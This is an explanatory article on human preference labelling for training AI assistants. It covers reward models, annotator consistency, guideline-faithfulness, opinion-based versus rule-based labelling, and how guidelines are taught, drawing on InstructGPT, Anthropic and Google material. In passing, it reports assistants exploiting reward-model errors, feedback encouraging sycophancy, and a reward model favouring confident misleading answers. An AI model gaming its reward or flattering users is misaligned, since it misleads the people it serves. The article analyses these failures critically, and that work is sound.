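# Consistency and guideline-faithfulness in human preference labelling, and how quality scores measure them

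## Preference labels, guidelines and what consistency means

Preference labelling means comparing an AI model's responses to the same prompt and recording which one is better. AI developers pay annotators (also called labellers, raters or AI trainers) to do this, and use the comparisons to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On most projects, annotators work from a guideline, a document that sets out how to judge a response.

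Developers need this work because of how they build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind these assistants. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Such a model continues a text instead of answering it. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, the model follows a quiz question with more quiz questions, because that is what usually comes next in its training text. Everything developers do afterwards to turn the predictor into an assistant is called post-training. This stage is difficult because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this is why comparisons became the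 stand-in for the missing formula.

### What an annotator sees and records

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she can take two common medicines together. Response A is warm and detailed but wrong on one point, while Response B is curt but correct. The annotator personally prefers A, but the guideline favours B.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and a preference label records which response an annotator judged better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write a labelled pair as (x, y1, y2, Z), where x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the responses, and Z is 1 if the annotator prefers y1 and 0 if they prefer y2.

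Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response over another. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to A or B before training, so an annotator who finds B barely better contributes the same label as one who finds it far better.

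The best-known early account of the whole procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how about 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. An annotator read the user's instruction beside a response, rated the response from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked all the responses to that prompt, between four and nine of them, from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine responses produced up to 36 labels. This collects data efficiently, but a single misplaced response can make as many as eight of the 36 labels wrong.

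A preference label is also only a relative judgement. Lambert notes that the winning response is often merely better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. A label for B in the medicines pair does not rule out that B is so curt that a pharmacist would object to it.

### From labels to a trained assistant

An assistant produces far too many responses during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a substitute judge. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for the responses that annotators would prefer. The usual bridge between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have rewards r1 and r2, then

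P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Let response B be y1 with a reward of 2, and response A be y2 with a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The reward model expects an annotator to choose B about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters: 12 and 11 would give the same answer, equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

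Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labels. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the response the annotator chose. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 for a label for B and 1.31 for a label for A. Each label changes the two rewards in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the rejected response, which is 0.27 if the annotator chose B and 0.73 if the annotator chose A. So an annotator who chooses A out of personal taste moves the rewards almost three times as far as one who follows the guideline and chooses B, and in the wrong direction.

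In the last step, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version of the assistant, because an assistant optimised too strongly for the reward exploits the reward model's mistakes. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later variant that needs less compute, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs.

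The method had such a large effect that annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement-learning step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the annotators' habits, good or bad, affected responses that no annotator ever saw. Some of those habits were specific to individual annotators. When Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into groups, reward models predicted the labels of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining annotators with 69.6% accuracy.

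As of 2026, developers use human labels alongside AI judges, which are models that compare responses in a person's place, and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches or code passes its tests. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) says that checkable rewards suit tasks with definite outcomes, while human feedback remains an option for more subjective ones. Its method combines the two, ranking responses first by correctness and then by a learned preference score. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as still central to post-training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave.

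Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages paid workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material in its summary of Gemini's training data. It is not public how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges. A checking program does not replace the judge. In the medicines question, a program might look up whether the two drugs interact, but choosing between a friendly answer with one error and a brusque answer with none takes a judge and a standard.

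### Guidelines and rubrics

The guideline supplies the standard, and in commercial projects the developer and the company that provides the annotators agree on it before work starts. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A rubric is a guideline set out as separate criteria. For the medicines pair, the criteria might be whether every claim about the drugs is correct, whether the response answers the question, and whether the tone is courteous, with a rule for what to do when they conflict.

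Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions for their final evaluations, which asked annotators to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Annotators could rank the more helpful response higher only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a "high stakes domain". The instructions gave medical advice as an example of such a domain.

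In the medicines pair, the exception does not apply even if A is much more helpful and its one error is slight, because the question is medical. The guideline therefore implies the label B. An annotator who remembered the first two conditions but forgot the last would choose A and believe that the guideline allowed it.

For borderline cases, the same document also advised annotators to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Someone who likes A could easily appeal to that principle. It does not apply here because the trade-off rule already settles the case, but whether a case is borderline is a judgement on which two careful readers may differ.

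The guideline can also change within a project. Annotators labelling the training data for InstructGPT were instructed to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. Under those instructions, there is a real case for preferring A, though one can object that a wrong answer about medicines does not help anybody. The right label for the same pair, judged by the same annotator, may therefore depend on which version of the guideline is in force.

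### Three kinds of consistency

Consistency means giving the same label to items that are alike in every respect the guideline treats as relevant. People use the word for three different things, and a project can have one without the others.

Annotators are consistent with one another when they choose the same response from the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues' training annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures are less impressive given that two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, and researchers have devised agreement statistics that correct for chance. A separate group of InstructGPT annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did, so higher agreement may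 not mean greater skill.

An annotator is consistent over time if they give the same label when shown the same pair again. Fatigue and lack of expertise both reduce this consistency. Liu and colleagues model an annotator as labelling each item either carefully or carelessly, and assume that a careless annotator picks a response at random. The annotator's second label would then match a careless first label only half the time. Liu and colleagues propose checking annotators by having them label the same pairs again, as an alternative to expert review. A changed label need not mean carelessness, though. An annotator may change a label after rereading the guideline, which lowers their consistency even though they now follow the guideline better.

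Consistency across similar items is harder to see. Another user might ask about a different pair of medicines, and again one response is warm but contains an error and the other is curt but correct. The annotator chooses the correct response for one user and the warm one for the other, perhaps because the second error looked smaller. The annotator has applied two different rules, but no item has two conflicting labels, so repeating a question or comparing labels with a colleague's may not reveal the inconsistency. Catching it requires first deciding which items count as alike, and only the guideline can settle that. Under the InstructGPT evaluation rules, changing the medicines makes no difference, but changing the subject to a birthday poem does, because the poem is not a high-stakes task. A reward model depends heavily on this kind of consistency because its purpose is to apply what it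 learned from labelled pairs to new ones.

### Reliability, validity and the consistent mistake

Suppose an annotator labels twenty pairs like the medicines pair, and the guideline favours the correct response in each. The annotator picks the warm response every time, repeats every choice when asked again, and agrees every time with a colleague who has the same taste. These labels are perfectly consistent in all three senses, but all twenty are wrong. A second annotator follows the guideline on sixteen pairs and picks the wrong response on four, which makes the labels less consistent but far more useful.

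The first annotator lacks guideline-faithfulness, which means giving the label the guideline implies even when one's own opinion differs. (The idea has little application in some projects, which want the annotator's own opinion.) If a guideline settles every item and every annotator follows it, they will all agree. But agreement does not show that annotators followed the guideline, because a shared taste or a shared misreading can also produce it. Two faithful annotators can still differ on an item the guideline leaves open. Any quality score, the number a project attaches to an annotator's work, therefore depends on which of these properties it measures.

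Measurement researchers have long distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement would give the same result, and validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. The three kinds of consistency are forms of reliability, while guideline-faithfulness belongs to validity. Developers have often assumed even reliability without showing evidence for it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

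Labels that follow the guideline can still lack validity, because the guideline itself can be wrong. Annotators judge a response within minutes of reading it, and *Who's in Charge?* cautions that most preference datasets capture such short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests. It adds that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy. In a plainer case, Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Annotators who followed the training instructions exactly were therefore not measuring what the developers most wanted.

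## Following a guideline versus giving an opinion

An annotator's opinion of a response can be reasonable and still make a dataset worse. A reward model gives each response a single score, so training has to combine the labels of all the annotators. When annotators apply different priorities, the resulting scores may not reflect the priorities of any one of them, or of the developer.

### How a minority's priorities enter the reward

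Suppose a guideline requires annotators to choose the more truthful response, however cold it sounds, but 40% of them put warmth first. A response that is both more truthful and warmer than the other receives 97% of the labels, but the more truthful response receives only 60% when the other is warmer.

A very simple reward model might score each response as

reward = a × truth + b × warmth

where truth and warmth are each 1 or 0, and training sets the weights a and b. When one response has both qualities and the other has neither, the gap between their rewards is a + b. When the qualities conflict, the truthful response leads by a − b. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators choose the higher-scoring response, so

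a + b = ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48

a − b = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

Half the sum of these results gives a ≈ 1.94, and half their difference gives b ≈ 1.54. The model therefore gives warmth almost as much weight as truth, although the guideline forbids trading truth for warmth. No annotator weighted the two this way either, since each put one quality firmly first.

If 97% had followed the guideline on the conflicts too, both equations would equal 3.48 and b would be 0. It would be exactly 0 because no pairs in the example tie on truth; a guideline that used warmth to break ties would give warmth some weight. Random label flips, if equally common in both kinds of pair, would also leave b at 0. Warmth gains weight here because the 40% all favour it.

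The truthful majority does not protect the guideline when responses are only partly true. On the conflicting pairs, the model still favours the truthful response by 60 to 40, so a developer who checked only which response it ranked higher would find nothing wrong. But if a warm answer with one error, like the one about the two medicines, gets half a point for truth, its reward is 0.97 + 1.54 = 2.51, while the curt and fully correct answer gets 1.94. Reinforcement learning would then push the assistant towards warm answers with errors in them.

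*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as each annotator's private ranking of truth and warmth. It proves that standard preference learning, including RLHF, combines labels from different hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. Under that rule, each voter gives a response one point for every rival they rank below it.

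Suppose 100 annotators rank the two answers about the medicines along with a third, which is lukewarm in tone and has two errors. The 60 who put truth first rank the curt answer top, then the warm one, then the lukewarm one. The 40 who put warmth first rank the warm answer top, then the lukewarm one, then the curt one. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the warm answer gets 60 + 80 = 140 points, the curt one 120 and the lukewarm one 40. The warm answer wins despite its error, even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the curt one. *Distributional Preference Learning* also points out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Someone who wanted a warmer assistant could rank curt answers last regardless of their merits.

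### Rule-based and opinion-based labelling

Asking annotators to apply one standard is a design choice, and some projects rightly choose otherwise. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, introduced the names most researchers now use for the two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief that the guideline spells out. In descriptive labelling, they report their own beliefs. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself, but they criticise projects that never choose between them, because these end up with data that captures neither the range of people's beliefs nor a single one.

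An experiment on hate speech illustrated the difference. Sixty annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The guideline group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines and disregarding their own feelings, as instructed. A control group answered the same question as the guideline group but had only a one-sentence definition, which said that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

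| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The guideline group agreed far more than the others. The short definition had no measurable effect, and annotators who had it disagreed over much the same posts as those who gave their opinions. People given only a one-sentence definition of a standard seem to keep using their own.

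Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose hard posts, taking only those that had split an earlier panel of three annotators two to one, and they balanced each group between men and women to encourage disagreement. That makes the 93.7% more impressive, but it also means the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. The control group's prompt also lacked the request to disregard personal feelings, so some of the effect may come from that request and not from the detailed criteria. The experiment measured only agreement, not faithfulness to the guidelines.

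Disagreement between annotators means different things under the two approaches. When annotators follow a guideline, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules were unclear, and researchers can find out which and fix it. When annotators give their opinions, disagreement may be what the researchers want to study, but it may also be a mistake, and without a correct answer it is hard to tell which. Agreement scores therefore cannot measure an annotator's performance in an opinion-based project. Such projects also need many annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language that collected opinions from 641 annotators, but on only 15 texts.

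Guidelines do not remove opinion altogether. Röttger and colleagues accept that every guideline has gaps that annotators must fill with their own judgement, and that biases persist even when instructions are explicit.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied the distinction to the training of language models. They separate the choice of which qualities annotators should judge from the choice of who defines those qualities. A developer can ask about "harmlessness" but let each annotator decide what it means, or ask only which summary is "best" but define a good summary in detail. Kirk and colleagues class OpenAI's instructions to its ChatGPT reviewers as rule-based. They also found both attitudes on a single page of an earlier paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which describes judging summaries as subjective and then discusses disagreement as noise.

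### Reporting facts and judging violations

A developer might try to keep opinion out by asking annotators only factual questions, such as whether a response contains an error or is courteous, and using a formula to turn their answers into a label. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach outside preference labelling in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it changes the labels.

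Researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, might prohibit large dogs. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people said whether each of the three features was present in each item, without seeing the rule. If a person reported any of the features, the researchers counted that as a violation. For each item, another twenty people read the rule, answered directly whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

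People who reported facts produced more violations under all four rules than people who judged violations directly, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Significant differences were more common among contentious items, occurring in 63% of the contentious meals. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew they were judging a violation were also less likely to say that the feature was there.

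To test whether the people judging violations simply knew more about the situation, Balagopalan and colleagues told a further group who reported facts what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes suited an office or school. A significant difference remained. Whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features did not matter either. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong finding could harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world.

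Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested them against people's direct judgements, the models trained on factual labels reported too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. This comparison assumes that the direct judgement is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues think it arguably is, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule.

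The term "descriptive" can mislead here. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for reports of facts, and they apply it to both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches because in both, people assess what a text is like. A project can give annotators one strict standard and still face the choice that Balagopalan and colleagues describe, between asking for facts and asking for a judgement. In the medicines pair, annotators' answers to "Does response A contain an error?" may not be compatible with their answers to "Which response does the guideline favour?" The gap between the two kinds of answer could well be smaller there than in the experiment, because an annotator comparing two chatbot answers isn't accusing anyone and so has less reason to give the benefit of the doubt.

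### Search raters and Anthropic's early annotators

Google has published the instructions for one very large rule-based project, the rating of its search results. The current edition of its *General Guidelines* (2025) is dated 11 September 2025 and runs to 182 pages. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) confirmed in October 2026 that no newer edition had replaced it. Unless a task specifies otherwise, raters must follow the instructions and examples and leave out their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". They should use their best judgement and represent the "cultural standards" of their "rating locale", the language and place they work in.

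These raters therefore judge on behalf of other people. The guidelines remind them that users come from many backgrounds and may have needs unlike their own. Judging for others is still difficult, and a rater could easily mistake personal taste for the taste of a whole country. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a shorter overview, puts the number of raters at about 16,000, all of whom have to pass a test on the guidelines.

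Rijo explains that Google wants a uniform standard because, without one, engineers could not tell whether a change to the ranking system had made results better or merely different. In 2023 Google ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments, in which raters compare results with and without a proposed change. If one group of raters liked long pages and the next liked short ones, an apparent improvement might only reflect which group did the rating.

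Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its early work on assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test training techniques rather than define "helpful" or "harmless", and they mostly let annotators "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They did tell annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest responses. But they did not expect much fact-checking, and annotators often chose responses with broken web links.

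Bai and colleagues selected annotators for the quality of their writing and conversation, and did not filter them by agreement. They later checked about 320 examples and found that Anthropic's researchers and the annotators agreed on only about 63% of labels. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspected that the sample was unlucky. The light instructions may not fully explain the low agreement, because the workers and the conversations also differed from those in other projects. The 63% is also not directly comparable with the 72.6% for InstructGPT's annotators, which is the rate of agreement among the annotators themselves.

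The loose approach still produced a good assistant for its time. Annotators preferred its responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model picked the better response in 86% of cases, while another team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. But the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content to an honest admission of ignorance. Annotators who reward a helpful manner without checking the facts would teach a model to make this mistake. Three cases are weak evidence, however, and the worst involved a response written by Anthropic's researchers, which may have looked unlike anything in the training data.

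Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) later examined this dataset in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They study discretion, the room an annotator has to decide which response is better when principles conflict or give no clear answer. In their example, a tired user asks for health advice. An annotator who puts accuracy first, one who wants to send the user to a doctor and one who wants to calm the user will each choose a different response, and the labels don't include their reasons. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators in Anthropic's data and a second safety dataset had too much discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily.

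Annotators have been compared with judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles. Legal precedents build up slowly, case by case, which leaves time to review and correct them. An annotator's choice has no such check, and it can affect millions of conversations at once after a developer releases the model trained on it.

### The pluralist objection

A pluralist would not treat the 40% who put warmth first as a source of error, as the analysis so far does, because pluralists hold that people can have conflicting values without any of them being mistaken. Some of these annotators may have looked after frightened relatives, and may know that a patient who gets a curt answer often stops reading. The person who wrote the guideline had values too, and was in a position to impose them. On this view, overruling the 40% replaces many people's judgement with one person's, which does not make the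 data neutral, and the high agreement that follows makes the result look like a fact about quality. Kirk and colleagues observe that, in practice, deciding which values a model should have means deciding whose values it should have.

There is evidence that groups of people rate responses differently and that these differences affect models trained on their ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal amounts of data from different groups. On their measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, training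 on ratings from liberal, White and female participants gave results 3.4 to 5 percentage points better than training on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

If groups differ like this, one standard can override the others. *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of human judgements about harmful AI behaviour, warns that averaging away disagreement risks an "algorithmic monoculture" that reflects only a narrow set of values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that developers have commercial reasons to smooth over differences, because a single coherent way of responding is easier to scale and sell. It adds that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve minority views if they committed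 to doing so.

Researchers in pluralistic alignment have proposed several ways to do this, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes the usual three. An "Overton" model covers the range of reasonable views on a question, a "steerable" model can adopt a particular set of values on request, and a "distributional" model gives different answers in proportion to how common each view is in a population. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), many researchers have measured how poorly models reflect the spread of human values, but few have tried to train a model to match it.

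The objection is strongest where people understand the question in the same way and still disagree, which the evidence does not always show. Ali and colleagues report disagreement on 85.3% of their items, but they count any difference on a five-point scale, even between a 4 and a 5. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. On toxicity, their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement) was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a group's ratings hardly reflect a shared view. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training data than a majority vote does, which may explain part of the drop in toxicity.

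Disagreement can also come from the wording of the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators are answering different questions, so they may disagree even if they share the same values. The remedy then is a clearer question, because a personalised model for each annotator would preserve the confusion. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some annotators have no stable opinion to report.

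### Making the choice open to dispute

Defenders of written rules can concede that every guideline favours somebody's values, but reply that a guideline at least makes the choice visible. Röttger and colleagues count this among the main benefits of rule-based labelling, because outsiders can read and challenge the belief that annotators had to apply. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which concerns how AI systems should form and express beliefs, similarly argues that people can inspect, dispute and revise explicit norms in a way they cannot with implicit policies.

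Opinion-based labels have this problem too, because somebody still has to choose the annotators. In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data at one stage, so the working definition of "helpful" depended heavily on the most prolific annotators. In the truth-and-warmth example, the weight of 1.54 on warmth came from the mix of people on the project. Nobody chose that number, and it isn't written down anywhere a critic could find it and object.

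The reply works only if people can read the guideline. Rijo recounts that Google's guidelines leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, before the company published an abridged version in 2013 and the full text in 2015. Until then, outsiders could dispute Google's choice only if they had seen a leaked copy. In *updating our search quality rating* (2015), which announced the full text, Google explained that the guidelines "reflect what Google thinks search users want". Readers who think users want something else can complain, but Google still decides what the guidelines say.

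Even a published guideline may not settle what the rule is. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) examines constitutions, which are lists of written principles that an AI model or a formula uses to work out preference labels. It argues that nobody can apply such a list as a rule until something determines which principles matter in a given case and how to resolve conflicts between them. Different reasonable methods of combining the same principles can produce materially different labels. Human annotators who follow a guideline face much the same problem. If the guideline asks for truth and warmth without ranking them, critics can learn little from reading it about which quality will take priority when the two conflict.

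Projects could close part of that gap by keeping better records. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually do not write down which part of the guideline they relied on, so nobody can later trace a label back to a rule. It proposes that they record the relevant guideline with each label. A critic could then see how annotators had applied the trade-off rule, and a project manager could see which rules annotators kept interpreting differently. However, annotators would have to do more work on every item.

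Annotators can also follow a uniform standard without making the assistant's answers uniform. Google's guidelines call for diverse results when a search involves many perspectives, and every rater has to apply that requirement, whatever their own politics. A developer could likewise instruct all annotators to prefer responses that present several reasonable views on a contested question, and the assistant would learn to show the range of opinion that pluralists want to protect. That does not help when a response has to favour one side, as it does when truth and warmth conflict, and the developer still has to decide whose priorities the guideline will contain. The developer could consult the public before labelling begins. Buyl and colleagues mention Collective Constitutional AI, which drew its principles from users instead of leaving them to the developer. The public's opinions then shape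 the guideline, and annotators can apply it without adding their own.

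## How guidelines are written, taught and revised

Once a developer has decided whose priorities a guideline will contain, someone has to put them into words that strangers can apply. This went badly in an early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four texts. In one task they picked the most positive continuation of a passage from a book, and in another they picked the best summary of a post on Reddit, a discussion site.

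The instructions for the Reddit task had four short points. A good summary was useful "in general", stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. Afterwards they labelled a sample of the items themselves and calculated how often two people had picked the same text.

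| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

On the summaries, annotators had got only about a sixth of the way from chance to complete agreement with the researchers. The researchers got about halfway with one another, so the task was hard even for the people who had set it. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and annotators, but its appendix shows that these are the rates between annotators.)

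Annotators also agreed with one another on the summaries more than they agreed with the researchers. We would expect this if annotators shared a rule of their own, but the margins of error are too wide for the difference to be strong evidence. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking whether a summary copied its sentences from the post. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time.

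Besides the short instructions, the speed of labelling was a problem. The model kept training while the labels came in, so Scale had to return them quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's labels.

### Teaching the standard

Several of the same researchers tried again a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements. Only then did they draft instructions for a larger group. The first annotators' questions became a list of frequently asked questions.

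New annotators were paid to train on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on the project, they had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. Once they were working, 10 to 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they had disagreed. Annotators could raise difficult cases in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. The researchers dismissed the lowest-performing annotators.

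This teaching was necessary because the written instructions left a lot out. They listed six qualities of a good summary, including accuracy and conciseness, and gave more weight to those near the top. But according to the instructions, there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality off against another, and annotators would learn to do this "through practice and feedback". Part of the standard therefore existed only in the researchers' worked examples. The instructions for rating accuracy were much stricter. On a scale from 1 to 7, a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score no higher than 5.

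On one set of pairs that the researchers had labelled heavily, annotators agreed with them 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), so the difference may be due to chance. Across the whole training set, annotators' estimated agreement with researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

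With only two summaries to choose from, chance agreement is 50%, so 77% is just over halfway from chance to complete agreement. That is a big improvement on 2019, but the teaching may not explain all of it, because the researchers had also started collecting labels in large batches, which made quality easier to control.

When the researchers discussed pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something. But people who have discussed a pair no longer judge it independently, and one of them may have given way. A discussion improves the guideline only if people then agree more often on pairs they have not discussed.

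### The InstructGPT instructions

The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for example by using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. A truthful response contains accurate information and does not mislead, so it should correct a false premise in a question. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment or important institutions.

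These definitions count response A's error in the medicines pair against it twice, as false information under truthfulness and as bad real-world advice under harmlessness. Response A's warmth earns little under helpfulness, where none of the examples mention tone. Harmlessness does cover kindness and consideration, so response B could be marked down if it were rude, but not just for being brief.

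The trade-off rule then favours B, because medical questions count as high-stakes. Read literally, the rule would favour B even if A's only mistake were the year one of the medicines went on sale. An annotator might reasonably find that absurd, and the instructions say only that truthfulness and harmlessness should take priority "in most cases". But annotators can apply the high-stakes condition consistently because it depends on the subject, not on how dangerous the error is. The rule's other two conditions, "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful", are matters of degree, and the rule gives no threshold for either.

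Another rule covers responses that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user. Suppose one answer wrongly tells the user to take the medicines an hour apart, and another wrongly tells her she can double the dose. The second ranks lower because doubling the dose could injure her. If the task does not make clear which is more harmful, annotators should mark a tie, so they don't have to choose by personal taste.

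The InstructGPT team gave labellers instructions but also screened candidates by comparing their answers with the researchers' on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking responses. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The team looked for 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective. Screening like this selects people who already share the researchers' judgement, which helps in cases the instructions don't cover but makes it harder to tell how much effect the instructions had.

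Agreement among the screened annotators was also no higher than in the unscreened group. The screened annotators had worked on the project while its instructions were changing, which might explain some of the gap. In *TaP* (2025), a later project on generating preference data, agreement between people approached 80% on 300 sampled items.

### Rewriting instructions after a pilot

A pilot, in which several annotators label the same items before the main work begins, can show which words in the guidelines they interpret differently. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) ran several pilots while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of AI models that judge responses to images. Three annotators judged whether each response was correct and, for general tasks, which of two responses was better. The annotators earned $250 an hour and included experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects,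 but they still disagreed often.

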